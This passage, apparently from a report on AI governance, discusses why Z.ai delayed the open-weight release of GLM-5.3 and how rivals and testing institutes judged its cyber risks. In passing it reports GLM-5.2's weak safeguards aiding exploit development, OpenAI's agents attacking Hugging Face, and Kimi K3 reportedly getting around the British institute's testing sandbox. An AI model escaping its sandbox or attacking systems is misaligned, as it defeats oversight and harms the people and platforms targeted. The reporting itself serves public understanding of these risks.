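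This delay, with early access for defenders, is the best candidate for a change in a developer's behaviour that came from the dialogues around the forums. The company's chief executive and chief scientist had each signed an IDAIS statement in 2024, and in April 2026 the scientists at IDAIS had asked for both measures.

That explanation is less convincing because Z.ai released its previous model, GLM-5.2, with open weights on 16 June 2026, after the same executives had signed the same statements. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. Between the two releases, the model's hacking ability improved and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Those two changes explain the delay better than signatures from 2024 do. The announcement was also good publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to release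 straight away suggests to customers that it is very capable.

Competitors publicly treated the threat as serious. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days later that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The article suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated. When the American and British institutes tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K3, it did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best proprietary models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. But K3 is a different model, so this result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

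According to The Standard, researchers also reported that K3 had got around the British institute's testing sandbox. In late October, Concordia AI reported that Kimi was limiting offensive cyber use. It is unclear what prompted the change, or whether the limits apply to the published weights as well as Moonshot's own service.
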